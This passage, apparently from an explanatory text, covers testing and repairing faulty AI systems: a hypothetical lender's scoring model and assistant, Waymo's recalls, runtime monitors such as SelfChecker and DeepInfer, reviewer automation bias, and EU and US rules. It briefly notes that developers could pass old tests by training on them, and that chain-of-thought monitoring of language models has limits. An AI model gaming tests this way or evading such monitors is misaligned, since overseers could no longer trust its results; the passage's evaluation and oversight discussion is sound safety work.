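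A case may have passed because of the fault. The 43-year-old with a new job and a debt-to-income ratio of 70% had a reasonable score of 31%, but 19 points came from the shortcut and only two from his debts. If retraining removed the shortcut and changed nothing else, his score would fall to 12%. The test would then fail, revealing that the model had always given debt too little weight.

The tester should therefore compare the two versions test by test. If a repair fixes four tests and breaks four others, the total number of failures stays the same, but four other kinds of applicant now get bad scores. She puts each newly broken test through the same six checks as any other failure.

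After a repair, a colleague should write new tests for the repaired group and neighbouring groups, and keep them from the developers until the repair is final. Rerunning the old tests isn't enough, because the developers know them. In the extreme case, they could add the 22 applicants the model failed on to the training data, with the scores the tester wants to see. The model might then pass all 22 tests and still fail on an applicant who is a year older.

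Fresh tests also become less reliable when developers reuse them to check successive repairs. A repair that still fails on 5% of the applicants it was meant to help has a 21% chance of passing 30 fresh tests. If the developers try five such repairs on the same 30 tests, and the results for each repair are independent, the chance that at least one passes all 30 is 70%. The tester therefore needs a new set of tests for the final check.

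She also needs a new random sample of ordinary applications. The earlier zero-failure bound applied to the old model.

### Waymo's recall over gates and chains

Public records show how Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, handled a series of such failures. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the taxis' driving. The reports described in NHTSA's *Investigation PE24016* included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and apparent violations of traffic signals or signs.

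Waymo gave its own account of the collisions with gates and chains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the form on which manufacturers report a defect. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more. None of them injured anyone. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on software updates when the investigation began. It released the final update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December.

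On 1 May 2025, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the older software in 1,212 vehicles. The last car had received the update four months earlier, so the recall changed nothing on the road. Its stated purpose was to fulfil reporting obligations.

Waymo marked the form's field for the cause "not reported". Elsewhere, Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection. These are different faults, and an outsider can't tell from the form which one the update corrected, or whether the update would also help with a rope across a driveway.

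Waymo also states that the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but it gives no rate. The last of the 16 happened on 11 December 2024, during the rollout, and the form doesn't show which version that car was running. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025. The agency cited this recall, an earlier one over a utility pole and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

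### An update that broke something else

On 20 August 2025, a month after NHTSA closed the case, Waymo released software with a new fault. Its cars had long had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

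The old features and the new prediction method together caused the failure. Testing the prediction method alone could easily have missed it, but rerunning earlier school-bus scenarios on the complete system might have found it. Waymo discovered the first incident through monitoring on 22 September and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

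Waymo's software updates may not have been enough to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after the updates. However, the rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

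That can't explain NHTSA's later finding that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported completing the remedy. The finding led NHTSA to open an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

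Waymo has also narrowed its permitted inputs. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records. Waymo called this an interim remedy while it worked on a final one.

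Restricting a system after a failure works only if the decision to lift the restriction is sound. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began to resume service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). By November, California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways over a series of such incidents, and Waymo had stopped freeway service nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* doesn't date the incidents, so it is unclear how many happened after the June update.

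### Plausibility checks in live use

Software can also check most of the lender's rules while the system is in use. It can reject a score outside the range from 0 to 1, compare each score with the simple formula's, or score an applicant a second time with more debt and check that the risk doesn't fall. A failed check has to trigger a fallback immediately. False alarms matter more than in testing, because each one delays a customer.

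The lender has to test the fallback as well. If it used the simple formula whenever the scoring model looked unreliable, it would estimate that the 19-year-old footballer had almost no risk of default. Referring him to a loan officer is a better fallback, but only if someone reads the referred cases.

Some monitors for neural networks look inside the model. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents one called SelfChecker, designed to give a better warning of wrong answers than the network's own probabilities. In one of the paper's image classifiers, 75% of the wrong answers had a top probability above 70%.

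A network processes an image in a series of layers, and sometimes an early layer points to the right answer but the final one doesn't. SelfChecker uses such disagreements in four steps:

1. It runs the training images through the network and records each layer's features. For every layer and class, it estimates how common different feature values are.
2. For a new image, it determines which class each layer's features resemble most.
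3. It counts only layers that proved useful on a separate set of labelled images. The selection can differ from class to class.
4. It raises an alarm if most of these layers point to a class other than the network's answer, and suggests an alternative.

The estimate in the first step places a small bell curve over each training example and adds the curves up. For a single feature *x* and *m* training examples *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, it is

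*f*(*x*) = (1 ÷ *mh*) × the sum of *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) ÷ *h*) over all examples,

where *K* is the bell curve and *h* sets its width. A higher value means that the feature is more typical of that class.

In an example with three layers, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 1. The layers point to 1, 6 and 6. If all three layers are counted, only one agrees with the network's answer, so SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests 6. For a handwritten 3 that the network reads correctly, the layers point to 3, 3 and 2, and SelfChecker raises no alarm.

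Across four image collections and three types of network, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of correct ones. It therefore missed about two in five errors. How useful its alarms are depends on how often the network is wrong:

| Wrong answers in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 303 | 194 | 61% |
| 100 | 61 | 202 | 23% |

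SelfChecker is also based on the assumption that inputs in use will resemble the training data. Its figures therefore don't show how well it would work on unfamiliar inputs, where a developer most needs a warning.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker and a newer monitor, DeepInfer. They had trouble running the published software even on its original data, and more trouble on other data. Some settings worked only for particular networks. The two programs also calculated measures such as the false-alarm rate differently, so their published figures aren't directly comparable.

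The researchers then compared three monitors, DeepInfer, SelfChecker and Prophecy, in a common framework. DeepInfer starts from an acceptable range of outputs and works backwards through the network to find conditions that the input should meet. Prophecy learns which patterns of neuron activity accompany right and wrong answers. DeepInfer generally did best on both tabular data and images, although the researchers had to modify it for images. SelfChecker appeared to need the most computing resources.

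The lender can't use SelfChecker on a model made of decision trees, because such a model has no layers. If the lender switched to a neural network, DeepInfer would be the natural tool to try first, because its developers designed it for tabular data and tested it on such data. The lender would still have to test DeepInfer's alarms on its own loan applications.

Newer monitors, such as the one proposed in 2026 for aircraft landing, also examine a network's internal features. A monitor for a language model can read the model's written reasoning, though OpenAI found limits to this approach with GPT-6 Astra.

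The lender can check its assistant's answers without seeing inside the model. A program can compare every amount in a reply with the borrower's account and block the reply if any differ. It can also generate five answers to the same question and refer the case to an employee unless all five reach the same outcome.

Suppose that in 30% of runs the assistant wrongly allows a borrower to skip July. If the runs are independent, the chance that all five answers are wrong is 0.2%. But all five will be right only 17% of the time, so the lender would refer most borrowers who ask this question. For the shortened message that got a wrong answer in eight of ten runs, all five would be wrong 33% of the time. If the assistant always makes the same mistake, the check will never detect it.

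### When to refer a case to a person

The lender can work out when a review is worth its cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs 2,000 euros and a review costs 40. If *p* is the probability that the automatic decision is wrong, the expected loss without a review is *p* × 2,000 euros. A review that catches every error pays off when

*p* × 2,000 > 40, or *p* > 2%.

This *p* is not the applicant's probability of default. The model might give someone a well-founded score of 31%, and rejecting him would then be the right decision. To estimate *p*, officers have to review random samples, including cases that triggered no check. Suppose they find these rates among 1,000 monthly applications:

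| Group | Applications | Wrong decisions | Expected loss per case | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 940 | 0.5% | 10 euros | No |
| Odds differ from the formula's by more than a factor of 3 | 50 | 6% | 120 euros | Yes |
| Income from farming | 10 | 15% | 300 euros | Yes |

Referring the last two groups costs 2,400 euros a month and prevents an average of 4.5 wrong decisions, which would have cost 9,000 euros. Reviewing the other 940 applications would cost another 37,600 euros and prevent losses of 9,400 euros. For this calculation, the lender needs samples large enough to estimate each group's error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 2%, officers would have to review about 150 of its cases without finding an error.

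The figure of 2,000 euros also depends on whose losses the lender counts. If it counts only its own lost profit, say 300 euros per wrongful rejection, its threshold for reviewing rejections rises to 13%. But the applicant may have to take a much more expensive loan elsewhere, and a lender that ignores this expense will review too few rejections.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

A review is worth less if the officer tends to agree with the model. Suppose officers notice only a share *r* of the wrong decisions. The threshold becomes

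*p* > 40 ÷ (*r* × 2,000),

which is 2.7% if they notice 75% of the errors and 8% if they notice 25%. A higher threshold means fewer referrals, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem, since three quarters of the errors in the referred cases would still get through.

Officers can also overturn correct decisions. If they notice 75% of the errors but reverse 1% of the correct decisions, and each wrong reversal costs the same 2,000 euros, the threshold rises to about 3.9%.

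ForHumanity (2021), an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI systems, wants each system to have a trained *overseer* who knows when to disregard, override or reverse an output and who avoids automation bias. ForHumanity offers no evidence that training achieves this, so the lender should measure whether it does.

An organization can test the officers who review the model's scores by mixing 40 applications with deliberately wrong scores into their work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 30, the 95% Wilson interval for their detection rate is 60% to 86%. Someone must remove all 40 before any applicant receives a decision. The share of decisions that officers overturn is a poor substitute for this test, because an officer who never overrules the model may be careless, or the model may have been right every time.

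The lender could also have officers write down their own estimate before they see the score. That takes longer, so the cost of a review may rise above 40 euros. Limiting the number of reviews per day may also help, since an officer with 100 cases has little time to question any of the scores.

### Who signs off and what customers are told

The person who built a model shouldn't decide alone whether its remaining faults are acceptable. ForHumanity proposes a testing committee that reports at least quarterly on the risks a company has found and hasn't removed. The overseer and separate risk and ethics committees then consider what to do about those risks.

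At Waymo, by contrast, the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving and, on 30 October 2025, ordered the urgent school-bus update, while the Safety Board decided on the recalls. The board decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December. If the update had waited for that decision, the cars would have driven with the fault for another month.

The lender could let the head of lending immediately send any group of applicants to officers, but require approval from a second manager before the model scores them again. Its board should approve any risk that the lender accepts on behalf of its customers.

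The lender should tell customers how the failure affects them. Applicants over 65 need to know that an employee will decide on their application and how long that will take. The lender should also look for those the model has already rejected and offer them a new decision, since they can't know about the fault. If the assistant wrongly told a borrower to skip a payment, the lender should contact her before the missed payment counts against her.

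Waymo did not have to notify any owners, because it owned all the recalled cars and had already updated them. The lender can correct its model in the same way, but that doesn't help someone it rejected last year.

### Legal duties in the EU

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the lender is the provider of a scoring model it developed for its own use. If the lender has reason to believe the model doesn't comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the model, as appropriate. If the model also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the lender must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

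Article 73 requires providers to promptly notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents arising from the use of their systems, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Act's 2024 text sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and shorter limits for the most serious cases.

The lender's 22 failed tests are not incidents in themselves, because no customer received those scores. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the model rejected real applicants because of their age, the lender would have to find out whether that was unlawful discrimination. A dated record of each failure would help it establish when it became aware of the problem.

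In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents. The reports should help to detect risks early and ensure accountability, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance also covers how to assess whether an AI system caused an incident, according to a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. That summary still lists the guidance as a draft.

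These duties don't apply to the lender yet. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Latvijas Banka, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the group that includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The amendment also makes it more important to record known failures. If another company becomes the provider of a system, for example by substantially modifying it, the original provider must generally share the system's known limitations and failure modes. A lender that passed its scoring model to a partner would then have to disclose the problem with older applicants.

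### Guidance for US banks

An American bank with the same two systems would face looser expectations. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and each bank should adapt its practices to its size, complexity and use of models.

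The guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

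The new guidance would cover the scoring model but not the assistant. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own. A bank would therefore have to set its own rules for the assistant, whose answers are harder to check than the scoring model's.
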